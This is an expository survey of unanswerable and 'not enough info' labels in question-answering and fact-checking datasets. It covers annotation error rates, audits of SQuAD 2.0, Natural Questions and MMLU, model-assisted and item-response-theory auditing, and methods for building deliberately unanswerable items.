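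Fact-checking datasets have a label that works like null. In *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had people check 185,445 short claims against the introductory sections of Wikipedia pages. Annotators marked each claim as supported or refuted and recorded the sentences that settled it. If nothing in Wikipedia could settle the claim, they marked it "not enough info". The guidelines advised them to spend no more than two to three minutes on a claim.

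Five annotators labelled each of 7,506 claims, and their agreement was 0.684 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For 1% of the data, Thorne and colleagues also asked experts to search all of Wikipedia, with no suggested time limit, for every sentence that could serve as evidence. The experts' selections included 95.42% of the evidence the ordinary annotators had chosen (precision), but the ordinary annotators had found only 72.36% of the evidence the experts chose (recall). The experts had both more skill and more time, so the comparison can't determine how much each contributed to the difference.

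The recall figure counts sentences, and one sentence is usually enough to settle a claim, so the figure doesn't mean that annotators mislabelled a quarter of the claims. For "Akshay Kumar is an actor", an expert listed 34 sentences, most of them from lists of films. An annotator who recorded only one of these would have very low recall but the right label. When Thorne and colleagues reviewed 227 examples themselves, they found only four wrong labels.

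Search programs later found some of the evidence that people had missed. The baseline system had found new evidence for 21.85% of a sample of 961 claims where it had got either the label or the evidence wrong. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) describes a competition in which 23 teams entered systems for the same job. Afterwards, volunteers from the teams and three of the organisers checked evidence that the systems had returned but that was not in the key, and added whatever was valid to the key.

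At the time of the report, the organisers had looked at 618 claims. They changed 87 "not enough info" labels, 44 to "supported" and 43 to "refuted", but overturned only three labels that were originally "supported" or "refuted". The test set has 6,666 "not enough info" labels, so at least 1.3% of them were wrong. The real rate is hard to estimate because the organisers deliberately favoured claims that many systems had failed, and a wrong label makes good systems fail. The method also partly explains why nearly all the overturned labels were "not enough info". One new sentence can overturn that label, but for a supported claim it usually just adds to the support, as happened with most of the 308 new sets of evidence for claims that already had some.

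*FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021) extended the task to whole Wikipedia pages, including tables. Its 87,026 claims are on average more than twice as long as FEVER's. Annotators' verdicts agreed at a kappa of 0.65 overall, and at 0.92 on the 42% of claims for which they chose identical evidence. Aly and colleagues infer that most disagreement comes from searching for evidence, not interpreting it. That is probably right, although claims for which two people choose identical evidence are also likely to be the easy ones.

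The rest of their analysis supports the same conclusion. In a third of the disagreements between two annotators, one had chosen "not enough info", even though only 5% of the claims carry that label. When annotators chose opposite verdicts, the causes included miscounted table cells, overlooked details in long claims and relevant pages that were hard to find.

### Missed answers and debatable answers

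Annotators also have different standards for an answer, so a null label can come from someone who saw the passage and did not think it was good enough. One item in Natural Questions asks where blood goes after it leaves the right ventricle. Of the 25 annotators, 14 chose "to the lungs" or part of that phrase, and six chose a more precise answer, such as a phrase naming the pulmonary arteries. The other five decided that the page had no adequate short answer.

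Guidelines can settle such cases in opposite ways. Suppose the claim is that Shakira is Canadian and Wikipedia calls her a Colombian singer. FEVER's annotators had to choose "not enough info" because she could hold two citizenships. Aly and colleagues found that verdict unnatural, so they told their annotators to mark a claim as refuted if, given the evidence, it would mislead them. Annotators who find the same evidence therefore give the claim a no-answer label in one dataset but not in the other, and neither label is a mistake.

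Showing everyone the disputed passage can distinguish the two kinds of disagreement. The disagreement disappears if someone missed the passage, but persists if the passage is debatable. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) describes a similar procedure for fact-checking datasets. An automatic filter flagged 344 of 1,749 items as suspicious, and two annotators then read a model's reasoning about each. When neither annotator saw a debatable point, the item counted as mislabelled if both found the reasoning correct, and as a model error if both found it incorrect. Ambiguous items went into a separate dataset.

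In *VeriTrail* (2025), freelancers judged whether a set of nine or ten articles supported a claim. They sometimes disagreed because an annotator had missed evidence or misapplied the instructions, and sometimes because the claim or the evidence allowed more than one reasonable reading. Agreement was lower on claims where someone had reported being unsure, so asking annotators how confident they are is an easy way to find items that need a second look.

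In some settings, people agree most when an answer is missing. *Do we need to answer that question?* (2026) had annotators judge whether the later part of a dialogue answers a question raised earlier, on a scale from 0 (not answered) to 2 (fully answered). They agreed most on 0, and most of the disagreement was about whether an answer was partial or full. The difference from FEVEROUS may be because dialogue annotators read a limited text and don't need to search an encyclopedia. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, but this result suggests that a no-answer label is no harder to assign than other labels when people can read all the text it covers.

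### Voting compared with checking

*TyDi QA-WANA* (Riley, Shakeri and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of 28,000 questions in languages of West Asia and North Africa, uses the majority judgment when one of three annotators disagrees with the other two about whether an article answers a question. The paper gives an example of each kind of error this can correct. In the first, two annotators found that an article on acids names two main groups, and the rule discards the third annotator's judgment that there was no answer. In the second, the question was when Ukraine adopted its first constitution. One annotator chose 28 June, which the article gives only as the date of Constitution Day, and the rule discards this wrong answer because the other two found none. The rule would also discard a correct answer that only one annotator had found.

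In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), three professional annotators checked 1,913 claims from language models' answers against the same preselected web pages, up to ten pages per claim. If even one annotator marked a claim as supported or refuted, that verdict replaced the others' "not enough info", because it came with evidence. A vote was used only when annotators were split between "supported" and "refuted".

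A rough calculation shows what each rule costs. Take 67.6% recall again, and suppose that an annotator reports a wrong answer on one empty item in ten. This is about what the 10% of wrong long answers in Natural Questions would imply if all of them fell on empty items. If all errors are independent, the rules perform as follows:

| An item counts as answerable if an answer comes from | Existing answers lost | Empty items that count as answerable |
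| --- | --- | --- |
| at least one of three annotators | 3.4% | 27.1% |
| at least two of three annotators | 24.7% | 2.8% |
| at least two of five annotators | 4.1% | 8.1% |

With the hidden answers of the earlier model, the losses in the top and bottom rows would both rise to about 10%.

Voting gives equal weight to annotators who report an answer and those who report none, even though a colleague can check a reported answer in a minute. If a reviewer checks every reported passage, a dataset builder can accept answers that only one annotator reported and still remove most of the wrong ones. The FEVER organisers did much the same with the evidence from competing systems.

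Relabelling is a weaker check when annotators start from the same passages. Niwa and colleagues had two more people relabel 50 claims, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of them. The new annotators received the passage behind the original judgement and did not search for more evidence. Their agreement is good evidence that the team read those passages correctly, but it provides little evidence about whether the team missed other relevant passages.

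### More time, and help from AI

Searching the web is much harder than searching a page, and recent studies give an idea of how strongly a failed web search suggests that a question has no answer. In *EvoBrowseComp*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 800 difficult questions with known answers by having AI agents collect facts from the web. Six people each tried 100 of them, with a browser but no AI assistant, and gave up on 78% after two hours. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) required people to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 31% of its questions and 30% of those in BrowseComp, the older web-search test.

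Suppose only half of a set of such questions had answers. By the formula above, one failed search like those Wang and colleagues observed would lower the probability that a question has an answer only from 50% to 44%. A failed search would lower it more for everyday questions, because these questions are hard by design. Checking was far easier than searching. When Wang and colleagues gave people the collected evidence for 400 questions, those people could verify the facts, the wording of the question and the reasoning that leads to the answer. Of the 400 questions, 87.8% passed all three checks.

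This difference suggests letting a model search and a person check. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) did this for statements in summaries that the source text does not support. Earlier annotators had often failed to list all of these errors, so the researchers told a language model to suggest as many as possible and then rejected the false ones themselves. Two of them judged 150 examples and agreed 88% of the time, with a kappa of 0.73. They could not decide whether some suggestions were real errors.

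LiveBrowseComp used a similar method to confirm that each question has only one answer. Several models proposed alternative answers, and people checked whether any of them met all the conditions. This rules out only the alternatives that the models proposed, and different models can miss the same answer, just as annotators can.

People can also find wrong labels by checking the items a model gets wrong. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) examined 25 "unanswerable" items from Natural Questions that its method had classified as answerable, and judged 11 of the labels wrong. It judged three of 25 wrong for SQuAD 2.0, where the text is a single paragraph and the question writers made the questions unanswerable on purpose. Neither figure estimates the error rate for the whole dataset, because items the method appears to misclassify are more likely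 to have wrong labels.

Automatic searches can also be less reliable when they label a claim unsupported. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), annotators reviewed labels from a program that compares claims with web evidence. They confirmed 97% of its "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. The annotators saw only the evidence the program had retrieved, so the gap comes from how the program assessed that evidence. When the evidence came from Wikipedia, they confirmed 76% of "supported" labels and 78% of "unsupported" ones.

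People may also become less careful when a model has annotated the data first. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) asked annotators to correct AI-generated entries in tables of emissions data and found that they had a weak tendency to leave errors unreported, which saves them work. Annotators with a less favourable attitude to AI were more accurate.

In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), people judged whether a cited passage supports a sentence fully, partly or not at all. People who worked alone gave the same verdict as GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in 56% of cases. People who saw the model's verdict first agreed with it in 72% of cases. The two groups worked on different topics, so the model's influence may not explain the whole difference. People who worked alone chose "no support" for 35% of the sentence-passage pairs, compared with 18%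 for the model on the same pairs.

Another person carefully judged 537 of the pairs again and agreed more with GPT-4o (a kappa of 0.27) than with the original annotators (0.07), which suggests that the model was not simply too generous. The passages were only 500 to 1,000 characters long and took less than a minute to read, but a person's "no" was still not always reliable.

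## Audits of questions labelled unanswerable

Once a dataset is public, others can search for answers that its annotators did not find. The share of "unanswerable" labels that turn out to be false ranges from 1% to well over half. The largest differences come from where the auditors looked and what they accepted as an answer.

### Blank answers in TREC

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises, began testing question-answering systems in 1999. For two years, every question had an answer somewhere in a fixed collection of documents. NIST then dropped this guarantee (Voorhees, 2001, *Overview of the TREC 2001 Question Answering Track*). A system had to return "NIL" to indicate that the collection contained no answer.

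NIST's assessors searched the collection while developing the questions and left the answer blank if they found none. According to NIST's *Main Task* (2002), a guide to the test's data, participants then found correct answers to some of the questions with blank answers. NIST does not say how many, so the assessors' error rate is unknown.

In the final key, NIL is the right response to 49 questions, which NIST describes as having "no known correct answer in the document set". The word "known" matters because, although the participants' systems served as a second search for answers, any answer that no system returned would still be missing from the key.

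TREC 2002 had 46 questions labelled unanswerable. Voorhees (2003) notes in *Overview of the TREC 2002 Question Answering Track* that systems also had to return a complete answer and nothing else. Earlier systems could return a snippet of text containing the answer, which made it less clear what they had found.

### Two error rates for SQuAD 2.0

Unlike TREC's questions, which assessors expected to have answers, the no-answer items in SQuAD 2.0 are unanswerable by design. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, paid crowdworkers to write 53,775 of them. For each paragraph of an article, a worker wrote up to five questions that referred to things in the paragraph but could not be answered from it alone. The paragraph also had to contain a plausible wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting right and gray whales, without naming it,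 and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked for the treaty's name, and a careless reader might answer with the name of the Act.

Workers had about seven minutes per paragraph and saw existing answerable questions for inspiration. If a worker wrote 25 or fewer questions on an article, Rajpurkar and colleagues discarded them, because workers who misunderstood the task tended to give up early.

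They then inspected 100 randomly chosen questions labelled unanswerable and found that the paragraph did answer 7 of them. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 14%. The development set they sampled from has 5,945 questions with this label, so about 400 of the labels are probably false, though the number could be anywhere from 170 to 830.

The other 93 labels are correct only in the sense that the paragraph doesn't answer the question. One question asks who discovered *Yersinia pestis*, the plague bacterium. Encyclopedias name Alexandre Yersin, but the paragraph reports only that researchers linked the bacterium to the Black Death in 2011. About a quarter of the sample were questions like this, where the paragraph doesn't settle the matter. In another 21 cases the worker had replaced a name, number or date with a different one. For example, a question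 about the sea-level projection in the fourth climate assessment report came with a paragraph that gives the projection from the third.

Vendrow and colleagues found far more problems in SQuAD 2.0. They removed 86 of 250 questions as badly written and corrected the answers to 4 others. Together these are 36% of the questions, more than the "up to 30%" they give in their text for reading tests.

The rates of 7% and 36% measure different faults. Rajpurkar and colleagues checked only whether questions labelled unanswerable had an answer. Vendrow and colleagues also included answerable questions, which make up about half of the development set, and checked whether each question was clear enough for a model's failure to be informative.

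One question they rejected was "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", which a crowdworker had made by changing "is" to "isn't" in an existing question. Someone who searches the paragraph for an answer would probably find none and keep the label, but would reject the question after checking whether it makes sense. The label is defensible, but abstaining does not show that a model understood much of the paragraph.

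Vendrow and colleagues corrected the answers to 4 questions, which is the closest comparison to the 7%. If half of their 250 questions were labelled unanswerable, a 7% error rate would predict about 9 false labels. Chance could explain the difference between 4 and 9. The 86 questions they removed may also have included some answerable ones, and their method, described below, can miss errors.

### The same labels under a wider scope

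Asai and Choi searched more thoroughly. They examined 800 questions that annotators had unanimously labelled null, 450 from Natural Questions and 350 from TyDi QA. For Natural Questions, they classified 100 questions by the reason for the missing answer and at first agreed on only about 70% of them. After discussing their differences, they agreed on more than 90% of new questions. For TyDi QA, they recruited five native speakers, who searched the web in their own language and in English.

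The 8% of "unanswerable" labels found to be false in Natural Questions includes only questions whose answers were in the document supplied with them. Another 25% of the labels were on factual questions that belonged with a different document. These counts can be used to calculate how many of the 450 labels would be false under progressively broader definitions of "answerable".

| The question counts as answerable if there is an answer in | False labels | Share |
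| --- | --- | --- |
| one passage of the document provided | 35 | 8% |
| any Wikipedia page, including tables | 64 | 14% |
| any web page | 154 | 34% |
| any web page or combination of pages, including long explanations | 270 | 60% |

These totals are approximate because some of the counts in Asai and Choi's paper are inconsistent. It gives the number of factual questions with the wrong document as 112 in one place and 119 in another. It also gives 119 as the number of answers found outside Wikipedia, but the percentage beside that figure implies 90. The last row also relies on Asai and Choi's judgement that the added questions are answerable, because they did not write out an answer to each one. One added question is about the difference between a Bernese mountain dog and a Swiss mountain dog.

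A label can become false in this way even if nobody made a mistake. One Japanese question asks how old the American football coach Vince Lombardi was when he died. The annotators correctly labelled it unanswerable from the document provided, which was about a voice actor who had played a character called Vincent. The auditor found the answer, 57, on Japanese Wikipedia's page about Lombardi. In general, if a scope $S_1$ is part of a larger scope $S_2$, a no-answer label that is true for $S_2$ must also be true for $S_1$, but the reverse does not follow, because the rest of $S_2$ may contain a valid answer.

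Small differences in scope can also change whether a question is answerable. TyDi QA removed tables and information boxes from its Wikipedia pages. Of the 200 answers to its factual questions that the auditors located, 46 were in the removed parts of the same page, where the annotators could not see them.

The last row of the table uses a different definition of a valid answer as well as a different place to look for one. Both datasets require an answer to come from a single passage, so a question about how many Indian states have an international border gets a no-answer label if the states appear in different paragraphs. Without that requirement, nearly all the no-answer labels that are still correct belong to ill-posed questions. In the sample, 38% of questions were too vague or subjective to have a definite answer, and 3% had a false premise. One of the vague questions was "the judds love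 can build a bridge album". Asai and Choi note that small edits would fix many of the ill-posed questions, so even this group exists partly because of the decision to keep search queries as people typed them.

The rates also vary a lot by language.

| Language | Questions | Answer missed in the document | Factual question with the wrong document |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English (Natural Questions) | 450 | 8% | 25% |
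| Bengali | 50 | 18% | 68% |
| Telugu | 50 | 12% | 74% |
| Japanese | 100 | 7% | 61% |
| Russian | 50 | 4% | 50% |
| Korean | 100 | 1% | 57% |

The difference between Bengali (9 of 50) and Korean (1 of 100) is too large to be due to chance. But each language had only one auditor, so the difference could come from how careful the original annotators were, which pages they read or how generous the auditor was.

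The auditor did not find an answer to every question in the right-hand column. In Telugu, about 37 questions fell into this group, but the auditor found only 23 answers, 14 of them outside Wikipedia. The answers to the rest may not be on the web, or may be somewhere one person would not find them.

A wider search also produces weaker answers. One Korean question asked about the largest Pokémon, but the document provided was about a Japanese voice actress. The auditor found the answer "Onix" on a fan page. Onix was the longest of the original 151 Pokémon, but Wailord, introduced in 2002, is much longer. If the "unanswerable" label covers the web, it is false because a correct answer exists, but the auditor's answer is out of date. Someone therefore has to grade an answer before using it to overturn a label.

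### Questions that were supposed to have an answer

An answer key can also list an answer for a question that has no valid one. MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test, has 14,042 four-option questions in 57 subjects. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 questions from each subject. The experts first checked whether the question and its options were clear. If so, they counted the correct options, and if there was exactly one, they compared it with the key. Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of MMLU questions are faulty.

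| Fault | Estimated share of MMLU |
| --- | --- |
| Unclear question | 2.47% |
| More than one correct option | 1.54% |
| Wrong option in the key | 1.42% |
| No correct option | 0.62% |
| Unclear options | 0.44% |

The 0.62% corresponds to about 87 questions. The experts found 35 such questions in their sample. Professional accounting had the most, with five in 100, while 42 of the 57 subjects had none. Gema and colleagues suggest that some arose when the test's builders removed the correct option while cutting five options to four.

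The category is narrower than "no valid answer" as used here, because some of the unclear questions also have no valid answer. For example, one econometrics question refers to "equation 16" without including it. If every unclear question had no valid answer, the total would be about 3.1%.

An expert can prove that no option is correct by checking all four. If the question has a single correct answer, it is sometimes quicker to work out that answer, because its absence from the options proves the claim. The experts could record the missing answer so that anyone who doubts the claim can check that answer.

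Questions about disputed facts are harder. One asks how corrupt Ethiopians considered their political parties in 2013, and the key's answer matches the figures on Our World in Data but conflicts with Transparency International's. The experts' agreement on the type of error also varied by subject, with kappa ranging from 0.64 in human sexuality to 0.96 in formal logic across five of the more error-prone subjects.

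Auditors make mistakes too. Vendrow and colleagues happened to check 100 mathematics questions that Gema and colleagues also audited, and the two audits agreed on 99. In the remaining case, an expert working for Gema and colleagues had accidentally replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

Questions that ask a model to choose the better of two responses can also have no valid answer. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, give an example from the programming language Rust. The task is to write a function that returns the second-smallest number in a list, or "None" if there isn't one. But the task also specifies an integer return type, which in Rust doesn't allow "None". Both responses return an arbitrary number instead, and the answer key lists one of them as better. In three mathematics questions, both responses contain the correct letter, but neither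 repeats it five times as the instructions require.

### Letting models choose what to check

Rereading every item takes a lot of work, so many auditors check only those where models' answers differ from the answer key. Vendrow and colleagues gave each question to several leading models and inspected it by hand if at least one model's answer differed from the key. They reasoned that the models' answers would tend to differ from the key if the key was wrong, and from one another if the question was badly written.

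Asai and Choi report enough detail to estimate how well this works for no-answer labels. They ran ETC, a question-answering model from 2020, on their Natural Questions sample. According to the original answer key, ETC should have abstained every time. It answered 7% of the vague questions, 24% of the factual questions with the wrong document, and 49% of the questions whose answer was in the document after all. An auditor who checked only the questions that ETC answered would have read about 83 of 442 and found about 17 of the 35 false labels. This takes much less reading than checking every question, but it misses about half of the errors. A current model would probably do better.

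Gema and colleagues asked models from 2024 or earlier directly whether an MMLU item was faulty. The best combination, Claude 3 Opus with passages from Wikipedia, caught 83% of the faulty items. Its F1 score, which combines the share of faulty items caught with the share of flagged items that are faulty, was only 29 out of 100, so most of the items it flagged must have been sound.

#### Item response theory

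A more refined method comes from the design of exams for people. Item response theory takes a table of who answered which question correctly, and estimates both the ability of each person and the properties of each question. Land and Bikel applied it to 114 models and 20,986 items from seven tests. In their version, the probability that model $m$ matches the key on item $i$ is

$$P(y_{im}=1)=c_i+(d_i-c_i)\,\sigma\bigl(a_i(\theta_m-b_i)\bigr)$$

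Here $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ is the item's difficulty and $a_i$ measures how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones. $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, so the probability moves from $c_i$ for very weak models to $d_i$ for very strong ones. On a sound item, $d_i$ should be close to 1, however hard the item is. If the answer key is wrong, stronger models should match it less often.

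Land and Bikel fit this curve to each item twice, once with $d_i$ fixed at 1 and once with $d_i$ fixed at 0. The average log-likelihood per model measures how well each curve explains the responses. If it is $L_1$ for the first fit and $L_0$ for the second, the item's score is

$$\Delta\ell = L_0 - L_1$$

A positive score means that the falling curve fits better, so the item is suspicious.

A made-up example with ten models shows what this measure can and cannot detect. For simplicity, the example treats each half of the group as a block with the same chance of matching the key.

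| Item | Matches among the five weakest models | Matches among the five strongest | $\Delta\ell$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard, with a correct key | 1 | 5 | −0.42 |
| Wrong key, and a better option exists | 3 | 0 | +0.27 |
| No valid option, and models guess | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The measure is better at finding a valid answer that the key overlooked than at finding a question with no valid answer. It flags an item with a wrong key because the strong models agree on a different answer. If no option is valid, they may have nothing to agree on, and then the item does not stand out. Land and Bikel's results fit this pattern, since items with duplicate options or no stable best answer were mostly near the bottom of their list of suspects. Before fitting, they had also dropped 137 items, including the Rust example, because the models' most popular response was tied or invalid.

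The refined method finds overlooked answers well. Excluding items where the choice was a matter of taste, 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had a wrong answer key. A much simpler method, counting how often the ten strongest models miss the key, reached 91.5%. The refined method also needs many models, as its precision among the top 100 items fell from 98% with 114 models to 71% with seven.

These percentages depend on another model's judgement. Checking some 20,000 items by hand was impractical, so GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, decided which answer keys were wrong after reading arguments from models on each side. Land and Bikel reviewed the top of the list themselves and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes endorsed a key when the item was a matter of taste.

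#### Why the counts are lower bounds

An audit of this kind can establish a minimum number of errors in a test if a person confirms each one, but it can't show that the other items are sound. Vendrow and colleagues point out that all models might interpret an ambiguous question the same way as the key, in which case nobody would inspect it. Land and Bikel left out 1,685 items on which every generative model gave the same answer. They examined the 27 where that answer contradicted the key, but their method can't show whether the rest are sound.

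Their figures allow a rough estimate of what the method misses. The method flagged 874 items, and GPT-5.4 judged 81% of them, about 710, to be mislabelled or a matter of taste. GPT-5.4 made the same judgement about 3% of the roughly 18,300 unflagged items, or about 550. The method therefore flagged only a little over half of the doubtful items.

This limitation is worse for no-answer labels than for ordinary answer keys. A model that fails to find an answer will usually abstain, which agrees with a false no-answer label, whereas a model that fails to solve an ordinary problem has no particular reason to pick the key's wrong answer. The harder an existing answer is to find, the more likely every model is to agree with the false label. Model-assisted audits are therefore good at removing false labels that a strong model can refute, and the false labels that remain are mostly those that nobody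 can yet refute.

Models that have seen the answer key during training cause a similar problem, since they may repeat its errors. In Land and Bikel's study, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the keys that the method had flagged as wrong in the preference tests, compared with 38% for similar models. Its training data may have overlapped with the tests, but its developers have not released the data needed to check. Gema and colleagues found that in law and formal logic, models matched MMLU's key about as often on faulty questions as on sound ones, or more often, which may be a sign of memorisation.

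Expert-level tests are harder to audit because few people can confirm that a flagged item is wrong. GPQA Diamond contains only graduate-level science questions that two independent experts answered correctly. Land and Bikel did not feel able to judge its answer keys, so they treated all 165 that they used as correct. Their method flagged six, which they counted as false alarms. One of the six asks which of four molecules has C3h symmetry. The keyed answer is a large molecule made of fused rings, but the models that disagree mostly choose triisopropyl borate. GPQA's writers designed the wrong options to look plausible, so strong models might converge on one of them even if the key is right. The same pattern would appear if the key were wrong or if both molecules had the symmetry, and only someone who works through the chemistry can tell which.

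## Questions and tasks made unanswerable on purpose

A test builder can avoid much of this searching by taking a question with a known answer and editing it to make it unanswerable. If the answer depends on a particular fact, deleting that fact should leave the question without an answer, and the builder can record the deletion as the reason for the label. Builders can use programs and language models to make thousands of such edits with little effort.

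Editing an item to make it unanswerable does not guarantee that it is. The edit blocks the route the builder used to reach the answer, but a no-answer label is correct only if no other route exists. Builders who checked their edited items found faults in 1% to 35% of them.

### Ways to remove an answer

The simplest edit is to delete a needed premise. The question about a dog's prednisone dose has this form because it omits the dog's weight. In *ReliableMath*, Xue, Zhu and colleagues (2025) made such questions from 313 solvable maths problems. GPT-4o identified one to three necessary conditions in each problem, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, then rewrote the problem without one of them.

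DeepSeek-R1 also wrote a version of each problem with an extra condition that contradicts an existing one. A crude example is adding the condition $x = 0$ to a problem that contains $\log x$. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, tried to make the contradiction harder to spot in their dataset UnsolvableQA. A model plans a contradiction inside the worked solution of a competition problem, then writes a new problem statement around it.

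In one of their problems, $N$ is the largest four-digit number that becomes divisible by 7 when any one of its digits is changed to 1. Dividing $N$ by 1,000 gives a quotient $Q$ and a remainder $R$, and the task is to find $Q + R$. The edit adds the condition that $N$ and $Q + R$ leave the same remainder when divided by 7. Only 5,624 and 5,694 have the digit property, so $N = 5{,}694$ and $Q + R = 5 + 694 = 699$. But dividing by 7 leaves a remainder of 3 for 5,694 and 6 for 699. A solver who works forward from the digit property finds this conflict only after solving the original problem.

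An edit can also swap one entity for another, as SQuAD 2.0's crowdworkers often did by hand. In *UNK-VQA*, Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2023) swapped entities in questions about photographs, for instance changing "bridge" to "tunnel". They also changed the photographs, by covering the relevant object or substituting a similar picture without it.

Tran, Do and colleagues (2023), in *AGent*, kept the questions and changed the text. They took questions from SQuAD 1.1, the older version of the test, in which every question has an answer, and paired each with ten other paragraphs that shared many words with the question. They did the same with pairs of paragraphs for HotpotQA, whose questions require information from more than one paragraph.

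A builder can make a multiple-choice question unanswerable by removing the correct option. For example, "Which of these numbers is prime: 4, 7, 9 or 15?" has no correct option once the 7 is removed.

Programming tasks usually come with a description and tests that run the finished code. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses a model to alter the tests so that they conflict with the description. One task asks for a function that counts the numbers in a range that are divisible by a given number and have as many even digits as odd ones. Between 10 and 20, the numbers divisible by 3 that qualify are 12 and 18, so the correct count is 2, but the altered test expects 3. Another kind of edit keeps the correct test and adds a copy with a different expected result, so the tests also contradict each other.

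An agent's task can become impossible when a tool or page disappears, as in the payment task with no payment tool. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to coding assistants in *Assessing the Answerability of Queries in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*. Each item in their dataset, RaCGEval, consists of a programmer's request and descriptions of three functions from a software library. To make an item unanswerable, they replaced the function the request needs with one that sounds relevant but does not help.

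### When an answer survives the edit

A deleted premise may follow from the premises that remain. Suppose a group buys 10 tickets for £86, adult tickets cost £11 and child tickets cost £7. How many adults are in the group? With $a$ adults and $c$ children,

$$11a + 7c = 86, \qquad a + c = 10$$

Substituting $c = 10 - a$ gives $4a = 16$, so there are four adults. Deleting the number of tickets leaves one equation with two unknowns, and this method no longer works.

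But the numbers of adults and children must be whole. With 0 to 7 adults, the group would have £86, £75, £64, £53, £42, £31, £20 or £9 left for child tickets. Only £42 is a multiple of £7, so the deletion makes the problem harder but leaves the same answer of four adults and six children.

The same deletion does make the problem unanswerable if the group bought 13 tickets for £95. One adult and 12 children would pay £95, but so would eight adults and one child, so the shortened problem has no unique answer. Counting equations and unknowns would have led to that conclusion in both cases, but the £86 problem still has a unique answer after the deletion.

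Swapped passages can fail in a similar way. Tran and colleagues list as unanswerable a question asking which federal republic of 50 states contains Keene, a community in Wabaunsee County, Kansas. The new passage describes Mexico's 31 states and mentions that Newbury, in the same county as Keene, is in the United States. The stated reason for the label is that the passage has no information about a republic of 50 states, but a reader can still infer the answer from Newbury's location.

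Some deleted facts are common knowledge. Another question in the same list asks for the atomic number of oxygen, and the new passage discusses only its atomic mass. Anyone who remembers some chemistry can answer 8, so the label "unanswerable" is true only if the answer has to come from the passage. Kim and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by choosing libraries that models were unlikely to have seen, including a private library, a beta release and versions of two popular Python libraries with the names changed. The researchers acknowledge that a model can still sometimes write the code from prior knowledge, without the missing description.

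Removing the keyed option from a multiple-choice question doesn't make it unanswerable if another option was also right, or if the key was wrong, because the edit then removes a wrong answer and leaves the right one. At the rates Gema and colleagues estimated for these two faults, applying this edit to every MMLU question without checking would mislabel more than 400 questions as unanswerable, about 3% of the total.

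Sometimes the edit doesn't change the answer. Guo and colleagues asked workers whether each edited question was still answerable, and 35.7% of the answerable ones kept their original answer. The researchers had excluded yes-or-no questions because negating one usually just turns a "yes" into a "no".

An absurd premise is not enough to make a question unanswerable either. *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems* (2024) presents 150 altered school problems with five types of flaw, including undefined variables, inconsistent conditions and illogical scenarios. An undefined variable usually removes the answer. But if five hens in a problem each laid exactly 2.5 eggs, the problem would still have a definite, if silly, total of 12.5.

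### How the builders checked their items

Checking is easier when a question is meant to have an answer. In *REVERSEMATH*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) hide a number in a solved problem, supply the original answer as a premise and ask for the hidden number, so they know the new answer before anyone solves the new problem. They still need a model to discard problems without a unique answer. If the original asks for the remainder when 17 is divided by 5, the reversed version asks which number leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, and 17 is one of infinitely many. The method guarantees that an answer exists, but establishing that it is unique means showing that no other answer exists.

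#### AGent: harder questions, more false labels

Tran and colleagues inspected 100 of their new question-passage pairs from each dataset and found that one SQuAD question and two HotpotQA questions were answerable. These rates are low, but the pairs still had to be processed further.

To find harder questions, Tran and colleagues trained six reading models and kept a question only if at least two of them tried to answer it. This favours questions wrongly labelled unanswerable, because models are likely to attempt a question that the new passage does answer. If one per cent of the 975,520 SQuAD pairs were mislabelled, that would be nearly 9,800 questions. If most of those survived the selection, they would make up about a tenth of the 89,432 remaining questions.

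A filter was supposed to remove them. It gave each question the score

$$V = c_a\,\alpha^{n_a} - c_u\,\beta^{n_u}$$

where $n_a$ models answered with total confidence $c_a$, $n_u$ models abstained with total confidence $c_u$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are adjustable constants. Tran and colleagues labelled 200 questions from each dataset by hand and set the cutoff so that the filter caught every answerable one. They then adjusted the constants to keep as many of the unanswerable ones as possible.

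The filter did less well on questions it had not been fitted to. Three experts reviewed 100 questions from each finished set and found that 6% of the SQuAD questions and 5% of the HotpotQA questions were answerable. That is 11 false labels in 200, compared with 3 in 200 before the selection. The samples are small, so chance could explain part of the increase, but some increase would be expected from the selection method.

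The expert reviewers first worked alone and wrote down their reasons, then saw one another's reasons wherever they disagreed. This lowered the estimated error rates from 10% and 9% to 6% and 5%. Tran and colleagues also mixed 20 answerable questions into each set, and by the end all three experts recognised them as answerable. Including such questions lets a builder measure whether checkers can find answers that exist. However, a perfect score on 20 questions is compatible with a recall of only about 86%, and these questions may have been easier than average because somebody had already found their answers.

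#### ReliableMath: two rounds of rejection

Xue and colleagues started with 1,706 rewritten problems. GPT-4o checked that each rewrite had changed only one condition, and DeepSeek-R1 judged whether the result was unsolvable. The two models passed 1,375 problems, of which human experts accepted 1,102 (80%). The models had therefore missed many of the faulty problems, and one of the two had also written the problems.

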